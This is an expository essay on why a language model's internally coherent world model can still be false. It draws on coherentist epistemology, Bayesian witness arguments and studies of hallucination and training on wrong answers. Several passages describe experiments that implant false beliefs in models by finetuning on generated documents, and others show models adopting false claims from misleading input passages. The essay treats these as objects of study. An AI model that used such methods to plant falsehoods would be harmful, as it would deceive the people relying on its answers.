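# Internal consistency and factual truth in learned world models

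## Consistency, truth and grounding in a learned model

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. In doing so, it encodes much of what the text describes, such as which rivers run through which cities, or what happens to a glass dropped on stone. A trained system's world model is what it has encoded about how things are and how they change, and uses to predict and infer. The basic training procedure compares the model's predictions only with the text and doesn't check whether the text is true, so the parts of a world model can fit together well and still be false.

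Suppose someone writes several hundred documents about a ferry strike at Port Tamsel in March 1994 and trains a model on them. The port and the strike are invented, but the documents are consistent with one another. In the newspaper reports, an encyclopedia entry, the harbour board's minutes and a retired deckhand's blog, the crews walk out on 3 March over a cut in night pay and go back twelve days later. When asked when the strike began and ended, the model's answers are 3 March and 15 March. When asked what stopped the ferries on 10 March, its answer is that the crews were on strike, although no document mentions that day. These answers are consistent with one another, but they are all false.

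Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, ran a real experiment similar to this one. They had GPT-4o invent events and write about each in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on ordinary web text with 5% of these documents mixed in, and tested them on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents. Scores rose, more for larger models, but stayed short of perfect, so the Port Tamsel model, which absorbs everything, is an idealisation. Scores also rose, though slightly less, on questions about invented events that the training documents left out, so some of the gain may come from the style of the material or from overlap between the stories. The models learned least from bare outlines of the same events, even though they had almost memorised the outlines.

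More training on a falsehood brings a model closer to applying it consistently. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 40,000 generated documents per falsehood, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then set tasks that the falsehood would affect only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 falsehoods, the trained models often used the false claim, though less reliably when it flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

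### How a language model learns and answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, because it lets them add the values for successive tokens instead of multiplying probabilities. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.72 and log-probability −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. A sentence that many training documents repeat tends to get a high log-probability whether or not it is true.

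Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

Between the input and the forecast, the model computes a long list of numbers, called internal activations, for each token at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To build a truth probe, a researcher labels statements already known to be true or false, records the model's activations for each one and fits the weights so that the totals separate the two groups.

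A model can produce an answer by taking the most probable token at every step or by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Drawing several answers to one question, called sampling, shows whether the model's probability is concentrated on one answer or spread over many.

### Consistent, coherent, accurate

A model's claims are consistent if none of them contradicts another. Repeated answers to the same question are also called consistent if they agree.

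Coherence requires more than consistency, because the claims must also support or predict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but each becomes more probable if the other two are true, which is how the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence in 1946. In symbols, for claims A, B and C, the condition is that P(A | B and C) > P(A), and likewise for B and for C. Three true remarks about copper, Portugal and chess would be consistent but would not meet this condition. The Port Tamsel answers meet it easily, since the strike's start date and length together determine its end date.

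Accuracy is the agreement of a claim with the facts, judged from outside the model. Coherence and accuracy can come apart in both directions, and all four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969, flew for eight days and splashed down on 24 July. | The Port Tamsel strike began on 3 March 1994, lasted twelve days and ended on 15 March. |
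| **Not coherent** | Asked five times when Apollo 11 splashed down, a model answers 24 July once and gives four other dates. The one answer is true. | Apollo 11 lifted off on 18 July 1969, flew for three days and splashed down on 30 July. |

The lower left cell covers a true answer that sits among others that contradict it. The answers cannot all be true, because a contradictory set always contains at least one falsehood. A contradiction therefore shows that something is wrong, but not which claim to drop. Coherence does not guarantee that anything is right, a difficulty that philosophers discuss as the isolation objection.

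Confidence is how sure a model is of an answer. Researchers measure it from the token probabilities, from the certainty the model states in words or as a percentage, or from the share of sampled answers that agree, and these measures can differ. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Measuring calibration requires an answer key. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Nothing in the Port Tamsel documents would lead the model to abstain. It assigns its probability to 3 March, and all of twenty samples would give that date.

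### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the document

The Port Tamsel answers are wrong about the world but match the training documents, so whether they count as errors depends on which of the two they are compared with. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) summarizes the field's terms for these comparisons, describing a factuality error as one that contradicts reality and a faithfulness error as one that departs from the context or instructions supplied to the model.

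The word "hallucination" has been used both for text that its source does not support and for text that is false. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage the source does not support, even a true one. As models became more general, it came to mean fluent but false text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separated the two standards by measuring faithfulness against the source and factuality against world knowledge. Today the term is commonly used in a broad sense, for a model's plausible statement that is false or unsupported.

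Liu and colleagues give an example in which the standards conflict. A passage in the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that as a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose making the standard explicit before judging. The evaluator specifies a reference world model (what counts as true for this task), a view (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes priority when two disagree). An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The reply about Holmes is therefore an error if the policy gives the passage priority over the real world, but not if the real world takes priority.

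Measured error rates depend heavily on the choice of standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both standards for the common case of a question with a short reference answer. Let R be the reference and c any claim in the model's answer.

- Under the faithfulness standard, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support some claim c.
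- Under the factual standard, the answer is a hallucination if R contradicts some claim c, or if some c is a specific, checkable claim and is untrue.

The standards give the same result for a bare correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference omits, and this case is common. One annotator labelled 900 model answers for factual correctness, and the researchers had other models judge the same answers. Under a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 127 of one model's 300 answers as hallucinations and missed 3 actual hallucinations. Under an instruction that asked for factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 16 and missed 17. The wording affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less. On the same 300 answers, it wrongly flagged 29 under the first instruction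 and 13 under the second. Interpreting a hallucination rate therefore requires knowing which instruction the judge received.

Even the factual standard depends on its reference, R, because a claim that contradicts R counts as an error whether or not R is right. If the answer key came from the Port Tamsel documents, a model that denied the strike would lose marks.

Models are also good at staying faithful to a false document. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took facts of local Czech and Slovak interest and made false versions by swapping in other people, places and dates. They asked nine open-weight models to write the data up as sentences, and a separate model, Kimi K3, scored from 1 to 5 how closely the sentences kept to the data. The large models averaged 4.94 on the true data and 4.92 on the false. Even the best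 model sorted inputs into true, false and fictional correctly only 54% of the time, but the large models also averaged 4.92 on the inputs they had themselves classed as false, which suggests that their faithfulness did not depend on failing to notice the falsehoods.

The opposite error also occurred. When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is historically correct but doesn't match the data.

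A model should follow its input when writing up data, but following the input is more worrying in question answering, where the user usually wants a factually correct answer. Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite the background passages for a set of questions to include plausible errors, then sampled 15 answers to each question from three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. With the misleading passages, the share of correct answers per question clustered near zero. The models' measured uncertainty stayed low on questions that they had mostly answered correctly without a passage but now mostly got wrong.

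In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked without a passage who the US president was and named Joe Biden, which was out of date but had been correct when the model was trained. Given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it adopted that name. The raw score of its top token rose from 30.62 to 45.28. The token's probability depends on its lead over other candidates, and its lead over the next one grew from under 5 to over 13. These are small models, but the example shows that a false document can both change a model's answer and raise its confidence.

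### Two senses of grounding

People often say that a model with such faults lacks grounding. The word has two main senses in this debate, and they lead to different remedies.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except through the people who interpret them. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word is defined only by other Chinese words. As a solution, Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to sensory images and to learned detectors for categories such as "horse".

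Language models trained only on text revived the question. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages and starts to answer them, though it has never encountered the things they write about, such as coconuts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that such models work entirely inside a "quoted environment" of other people's sentences. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models, particularly those finetuned on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that their internal states need in order to refer to things in it.

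*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects further replies. Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can supply. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from. Pavlick would settle the question by studying the models' representations. About half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

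The other sense of grounding concerns evidence, and it is the one that matters when relying on a model's answers. A claim is grounded in this sense if it is linked to something outside the model that could show it wrong, such as a source, a measurement or a proof check. This is stricter than what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, a link between language and a store of information, because they allow that a model's own weights may be that store. If a model learned of the strike from the Port Tamsel documents, checking the claim against its weights will confirm it every time. A link to an outside document can also mislead if the document is false.

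Settling the debate about whether a model's words have meaning would not settle whether its statements are true. The sentence "the crews walked out on 3 March" has to mean something before it can be false, but a person can understand it perfectly and still be misinformed about what happened. Someone who thinks that a model's words have no meaning of their own can still look up the source the model cites.

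The information available inside the Port Tamsel model consists of its token probabilities, its activations, any number of sampled answers, and whatever it learned from the rest of its training text, which might include a list of ports that omits Tamsel. All of this came from text that nobody had checked. What information inside a system could show that a coherent picture is false?

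## Deciding when agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about human beliefs. According to coherentism, a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. According to its main rival, foundationalism, some beliefs are justified without relying on other beliefs, for instance by perception, and these support the rest.

Critics of coherentism raise the isolation objection, which is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and have no connection with the world. They add that for any coherent system, someone could in principle construct another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it. A second set of Port Tamsel documents might describe a storm that kept the ferries in harbour for the same twelve days, with no strike. The two accounts can't both be true, and a reader couldn't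 use coherence to choose between them.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour answered these objections in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) by requiring continuing observational input. People constantly find themselves with beliefs they did not infer from anything, such as the belief that a dog is barking outside. BonJour called these cognitively spontaneous. For him, coherence counts in favour of a system only if the system treats a good range of such beliefs as reliable and stays coherent as new ones arrive. An invented story would probably soon conflict with the new beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most influential coherentists give some special role to beliefs close to experience. Many of their theories therefore resemble weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs start with a little credibility of their own, which coherence can increase.

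Does coherence need that little credibility to start with? BonJour thought not, and the dispute turned on an example about witnesses.

### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 C. I. Lewis described "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but their agreement can make it highly probable, because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of other stories. Lewis compared chance agreement on one falsehood to drawing the single white marble from a huge collection several times in a row. He also insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it.

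BonJour disagreed, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if their reports had no credibility to begin with. Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* quotes a passage in which BonJour extended the claim to witnesses who are all habitual liars.

Probability theory can settle a precise version of this dispute. Let A be the claim, and let E1 and E2 be the events that the first and second witnesses report A. Three conditions matter:

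- Conditional independence: P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A). Given the truth or falsity of A, the first report makes the second neither more nor less likely.
- No individual credibility: P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A). Either report alone leaves the probability of A where it was.
- Justification by coherence: P(A | E1, E2) > P(A). The two reports together raise the probability of A.

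BonJour's claim requires all three to hold at once. Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that they can't, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The derivation is short using odds, where the odds of A are P(A) / P(not-A).

1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A after both reports are the original odds multiplied by P(E1, E2 | A) / P(E1, E2 | not-A).
2. Conditional independence lets us split that fraction into P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A) and P(E2 | A) / P(E2 | not-A). Each of these is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier a report is if the claim is true than if it is false.
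3. After E1 alone, the odds of A are the original odds multiplied by E1's likelihood ratio. If E1 has no individual credibility, the odds do not change, so this ratio must be 1. The same goes for E2.
4. The odds after both reports are therefore the original odds × 1 × 1, and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

Adding more witnesses of this kind only adds more factors of 1. If the ratios are greater than 1, each independent report raises the probability further, as Lewis said. The result depends on this definition of independence. Lewis's definition was weaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that BonJour's combination is possible under it.

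### A worked calculation

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Reports received | Odds of the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| One | 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 | 0.31 |
| Two independent | 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9 | 0.64 |
| Three independent | 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9 | 0.88 |
| One, plus two copies of it | 1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9 | 0.31 |
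| Three worthless | 1/9 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/9 | 0.10 |

A copy of a report adds no evidence that the report is true. Once the first report exists, the copyist will repeat it whether or not it is true, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1.

Many real cases lie between copying and independence. Suppose each witness, when reporting independently, reports a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, but half the time the second witness copies the first. Once the first witness has reported the claim, the second also reports it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second report's likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.5. With a prior of 0.1, the probability that the claim is true after both reports is 0.40 instead of 0.64.

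Witnesses can fail to be independent even if they have had no contact with each other. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), describe a murder case in which one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but they would be much weaker evidence if all three sources had seen only the jacket and two of them had inferred the knife and the affair from it. Bovens and Hartmann therefore require each source to learn its own fact by observing it, uninfluenced by the other reports or the facts behind them.

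Memories often fail this test. In *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book on the subject, Huemer (2006) agrees with Olsson that a person who seems to remember one thing becomes more likely to "remember" other things consistent with it. The Port Tamsel documents fail the test completely, because one person invented both the harbour board's minutes and the deckhand's blog, which look like separate sources.

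### Many possible errors, or one

The likelihood ratio of 4 in the worked example was arbitrary. In practice, the ratio depends heavily on how many different false reports a mistaken witness might have given.

The nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole gave a formula for yes-or-no questions. If two independent witnesses each give the right answer with probability p, the probability that they are right when they agree is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). This is 0.69 if each witness is right 60% of the time, but only about 0.01 if each is right 10% of the time. By this formula, agreement among BonJour's liars would make their answer less likely to be true.

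Most questions have more than two possible answers, however. Huemer's 1997 paper gives a formula for n equally likely answers, which van Cleve uses to reassess the dispute. If wrong answers are spread evenly, two mistaken witnesses pick the same one with probability 1 / (n − 1). When two witnesses agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / (n − 1)).

For witnesses who are right only 30% of the time, the formula gives 0.16 with two possible answers, 0.62 with ten (such as the last digit of a number plate) and 0.95 with a hundred. (Van Cleve's chapter prints 0.86 for the last case, which does not match the formula.) BonJour was therefore right that agreement between witnesses can be convincing even if they are wrong more often than not. But they have to do better than guessing, because if p is exactly 1/n, the formula returns 1/n, which is the earlier result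 about worthless reports.

The formula also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the possible falsehoods. Suppose instead that, in the case with a hundred possible answers, half of all wrong answers go to one popular falsehood and the rest are spread over the other 98. The probability that two agreeing witnesses are right then drops from 0.95 to 0.42. If every mistaken witness gives the popular falsehood, it drops to 0.16, the same as if there were only two possible answers. Passengers who have all read the same misprinted timetable will agree on the wrong departure time, even though none of them copied another. AI models can share errors in a similar way.

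Agreement on a specific detail can be hard to interpret. If two people both say that a ferry left at 14:37, they agree on one of many possible times, which is good evidence if they looked at their watches. If they got the time from the timetable, their agreement on the exact minute adds no support beyond that of the timetable itself.

### Measuring coherence

Identical reports are the simplest case of coherence, but usually the claims differ and support one another more loosely. Van Cleve gives the example of someone who seems to remember seeing a skunk last night, seems to remember smelling one, and now finds the garbage can knocked over. These make one another more probable, but only given general knowledge about skunks and garbage cans, which the person learned from experience and now has to remember. If memory supplies both the particular facts and the generalisations that connect them,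 coherence among memories already depends on trusting some of them. Van Cleve concludes, following Bertrand Russell, that some memories must be credible enough for knowledge without help from coherence, unless the connections can make memories more credible without the person knowing about them.

Several philosophers have tried to measure this looser kind of coherence with probabilities. The simplest measure is the probability that all the claims are true together, but it can be the same for claims that agree to different degrees. If there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses both name John, the joint probability is 0.1. If one instead says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary", they agree less, but the joint probability is still 0.1 because both are right only if John did it.

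The relative overlap measure, which Glass and Olsson proposed independently, divides by the probability that at least one of the claims is true:

C1(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B).

Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides instead by the product of the separate probabilities, which is what the joint probability would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

C2(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

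The claims support each other if C2 is above 1 and count against each other if it is below 1. Both measures extend straightforwardly to more than two claims.

| What the two witnesses say | Joint probability | Relative overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John did it" and "John did it" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| "John, Paul or Mary did it", twice | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "John or James" and "John or Mary" | 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.5 |

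Relative overlap is 1 whenever the witnesses agree completely, while Shogenji's measure is higher when they agree on something more specific. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) describes relative overlap as a measure of how well claims agree and Shogenji's as a measure of how striking the agreement is. Philosophers have since proposed many other measures and have not settled on one.

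Whichever measure of coherence one uses, a more coherent set of claims might not be more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it can even be less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These two claims fit together poorly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. But Rick's claim could also be false, so the three claims are less likely to all be true than the first two.

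To put numbers on this, suppose that 2% of the animals Tweety might be are penguins, 1% are other flightless birds, 47% are birds that fly, 47% are flightless animals that aren't birds, and 3% are flying animals that aren't birds. Adding Rick's claim raises Shogenji's measure from 0.12 to 4, while the joint probability falls from 0.03 to 0.02. (Relative overlap falls too, from 0.031 to 0.021. Adding a claim can never raise it, which critics regard as a flaw in the measure.)

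Klein and Warfield's argument leaves out the fact that Jane, Carl and Rick reported the three claims. Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed out in 2002 that we should compare the probabilities given the reports, and they found cases in which the larger, more coherent set is more probable. Tweety can be such a case. If, as before, each report is independent and four times as likely when its claim is true, the probability that Jane and Carl are both right is 0.11 given their two reports, while the probability that all three are right is 0.24 given all three reports. Rick's report adds a claim that could be false, but it also makes the other two reports more believable.

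### The impossibility theorems

The reply to Klein and Warfield leaves open whether more coherent reports are generally more likely to be true. Two theorems count against this claim even when it is limited to independent sources with some credibility and everything else is equal. The claim needs that last condition because no one expects more coherent reports to be more probable when they come from worse sources.

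Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims. Both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, 0.05, but they differ in how the rest of the probability is distributed:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

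Suppose that an independent source reports each claim, and let x be the probability of a report if its claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. Each false claim in a set then multiplies the weight of that possibility by x. If a0, a1, a2 and a3 are the four probabilities in a row of the table, the probability that the whole set is true, given the reports, is

a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³).

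With very reliable sources (x = 0.1), the result is 0.61 for S and 0.65 for T. Such sources rarely make even one mistake, so the column for one false claim matters most, and S has more probability there. With less reliable sources (x = 0.5), the result is 0.17 for S and 0.15 for T, because two mistakes are now a serious possibility and T has 0.70 in the column for two false claims. A measure that ranks S as more coherent therefore picks the wrong set when sources are very reliable, and one that ranks T as more coherent picks the wrong set when they are less reliable. Relative overlap, for example, is 0.11 for S and 0.05 for T, so it fails with very reliable sources.

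Olsson's theorem needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability r, or entirely unreliable. An unreliable witness asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior, h, whether or not it is true. After both witnesses have asserted the claim, its probability is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

For a fixed r, this probability falls as h increases to r / (1 + r), then rises again. Agreement on a very improbable claim is good evidence because unreliable witnesses would rarely both assert it. A very probable claim remains probable after agreement because it was probable to begin with.

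The ten suspects show how this produces a counterexample:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Both say "John" (h = 0.1) | Both say "John, Paul or Mary" (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Shogenji's measure ranks agreement on John as more coherent, but when r is 0.05 that agreement is the less probable of the two. A measure with the opposite ranking would fail when r is 0.50. Olsson proves the same result for any two priors below one half by moving the lowest point to the left or right of both, and then extends the argument to higher priors. A measure avoids this failure only if it gives every case of complete agreement between two witnesses the same score. Relative overlap does this, but its score then can't help us judge how probable the agreed claim is.

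In both theorems, the probability of a set of reports depends on how reliable the sources are, not only on what the reports say. Reliability can even change which of two sets is more probable, and we can't infer it from the contents alone.

### Replies from coherentism's defenders

Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind these proofs. Huemer, whose 1997 argument contributed to the case against coherentism, later decided that it did not refute the view. His *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) replaces conditional independence with the requirement that, given the first report, the second is more likely if A is true than if A is false: P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A). It also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not back it up: P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A), and likewise with the witnesses swapped. These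 conditions are compatible with justification by coherence.

For example, let A have a prior probability of 0.10. If A is true, both witnesses assert it with probability 0.4, each of them alone with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.2. If A is false, both assert it with probability 0.1, each alone with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.5. An assertion by only one witness is equally likely whether A is true or false, so it leaves the probability of A at 0.10, while agreement raises it to 0.31. But someone who hears the first witness and doesn't yet know what the second will say should already raise the probability of A to 0.18, because the second may well agree. The single report therefore has some credibility by the original definition. Huemer regards the probabilistic objection as answered but still finds coherentism implausible.

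Other critics question what "everything else equal" should include. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that other plausible conditions avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. Huemer would also hold fixed the prior probability of each separate claim. That rules out comparing S with T, because the three priors add up to 0.85 in S and 1.25 in T. But Bovens and Hartmann already hold the joint prior fixed. Shogenji's measure is the joint prior divided by the product of the separate ones, so it cannot vary if those are fixed too. Bovens and Hartmann prefer to give up the idea that every pair of sets can be ranked. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they rank one set above another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability.

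A more radical reply drops probability altogether. In Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, claims cohere if one explains the other or if they jointly explain something, and they conflict if they contradict each other or offer competing explanations. The best division into accepted and rejected claims is the one that satisfies the most of these constraints. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) applies this method to witnesses. With one witness of unknown reliability, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie at two constraints each. With two witnesses who agree and have had no observed contact, the best division accepts that both are truthful and independent, and it satisfies 12 constraints, which seems to preserve BonJour's intuition.

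But the margin is thin. The rival story, in which both witnesses are misleading and have colluded, scores 11 on a count of the constraints in Poston's model. The two stories would tie without the evidence that nobody saw the witnesses in contact, which independence explains but collusion does not. Poston's model also leaves out the possibility that both witnesses innocently relied on the same false source, which would explain their agreement without any contact. So explanatory coherence may not need individual credibility, but in this example it needs independent evidence about where the reports came from. Thagard's theory also gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own. According to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of Poston's book, Poston similarly concedes in defending coherentism that a claim has some initial merit merely because someone believes it.

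Staffan Angere accepted the theorems and asked how often coherence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in his computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures, though some measures did better than others. This supports using coherence as a rule of thumb. The support is weaker when someone has selected or written the reports to fit together, since those cases may be nothing like the simulated ones.

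Conflict between reports is often more informative than agreement, because it shows an investigator where to look. In the Tweety example, after Jane and Carl had both reported, the probability that both their claims were true was only 0.11, which is a good reason to ask Rick. Small discrepancies can also be mildly reassuring, because witnesses who had copied a story would tend to repeat its details exactly.

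### A checklist for agreement

Before treating agreement among several reports as evidence, it helps to work through these points in order:

1. Estimate the credibility of each report. How much likelier is the report if the claim is true than if it is false? The best guide is the source's record on similar questions whose answers someone has established by other means. If the ratio is close to 1, more reports of the same kind will not help.
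2. Trace each report back to its origin. Reports that copy one source, or that draw inferences from a single observation, count roughly as one report, so the Port Tamsel newspaper articles, minutes and blog count as one. If the origins are unclear, calculate the result both ways. In the worked example, two reports give 0.64 if they are independent and 0.31 if one copies the other.
3. List the wrong answers that a mistaken source could plausibly have given. Agreement on one answer out of a hundred is strong evidence if errors scatter. If a misprint, a popular myth or a common assumption would draw most errors to the same place, treat the question as if it had only two possible answers.

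## Finding out which falsehoods training leaves in place

A training corpus contains many reports that contradict one another, and usually nothing marks which of them are true. Suppose that half the documents that raise a question answer it with A and the other half with B. Training reduces a model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss on this question is

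−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

Suppose a model gives answer A probability q and answer B probability 1 − q. If the training documents are split evenly between the two answers, the loss is lowest at q = 0.5. If 80% of them answer B, the loss is lowest at q = 0.2, whichever answer is true. A model that fitted its corpus perfectly would therefore give the false answer at the same rate as the documents in it.

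Real models fit their training data imperfectly, and some falsehoods are harder to fit than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this gives true answers an advantage when true and false answers are equally common. Krestnikov has revised the paper since it first appeared in March 2026 and withdrawn several of the original claims, so the results below come from the current version.

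### The compression argument

Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a text to which the model assigns probability p. A lower loss therefore means a shorter code. The minimum description length principle extends this idea to choosing between models. The best model M is the one that minimises L(M) + L(D | M), the length of the model's description plus the length of the data D when encoded using the model.

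A training corpus might contain 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A code for this corpus must contain the correct rules, a description of what produces the wrong answers, and a record of which of the two applies to each text. If each wrong answer comes from one of 12 possible errors, picked at random, specifying the errors takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits per problem, or about 17,900 bits in total. If one false rule produces them all, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, the code contains that rule once and needs no more bits to specify the errors. The false rule is about as long as the correct one, which expands a(b + c) as ab + ac.

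Predicting scattered errors therefore takes a lot of information, while a systematic false rule is about as simple as the true one. A model that learns simple regularities most easily should give correct answers more probability than their share of the training data when the errors are scattered, but not when one false rule produces them. The Port Tamsel strike would likewise be easy to learn, because a start date, a length and a cause determine most of what the documents report.

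This is an argument about an ideal compressor, and actual training may work differently.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on a corpus of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

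To measure what a model had learned, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all the wrong solutions).

A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score exactly 50%, no matter how many wrong solutions were possible. Pairwise accuracy, the more common measure, is the percentage of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability per token to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution.

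| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors and none over a coherent false rule. The figures slightly below 50% in the last column don't show a preference for falsehood, because the false rule's solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share at the largest size was 49.3%.

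The low shares of the smaller models under random errors are also hard to interpret, because small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any wrong answers, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for correct answers that the shares don't reveal. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the share under random errors was above 50% for models with 12 million parameters or more and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

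A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result for coherent errors. Krestnikov applied one consistent substitution to half the paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". On new pairs of paragraphs, the models gave the true version the higher probability 45.9% to 48.7% of the time.

### Why pairwise accuracy exaggerated the effect

Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 evenly among 12 wrong ones, about 0.04 each. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, even though half of its probability is on falsehoods. The correct solution beats each wrong one only because that half is split among so many of them.

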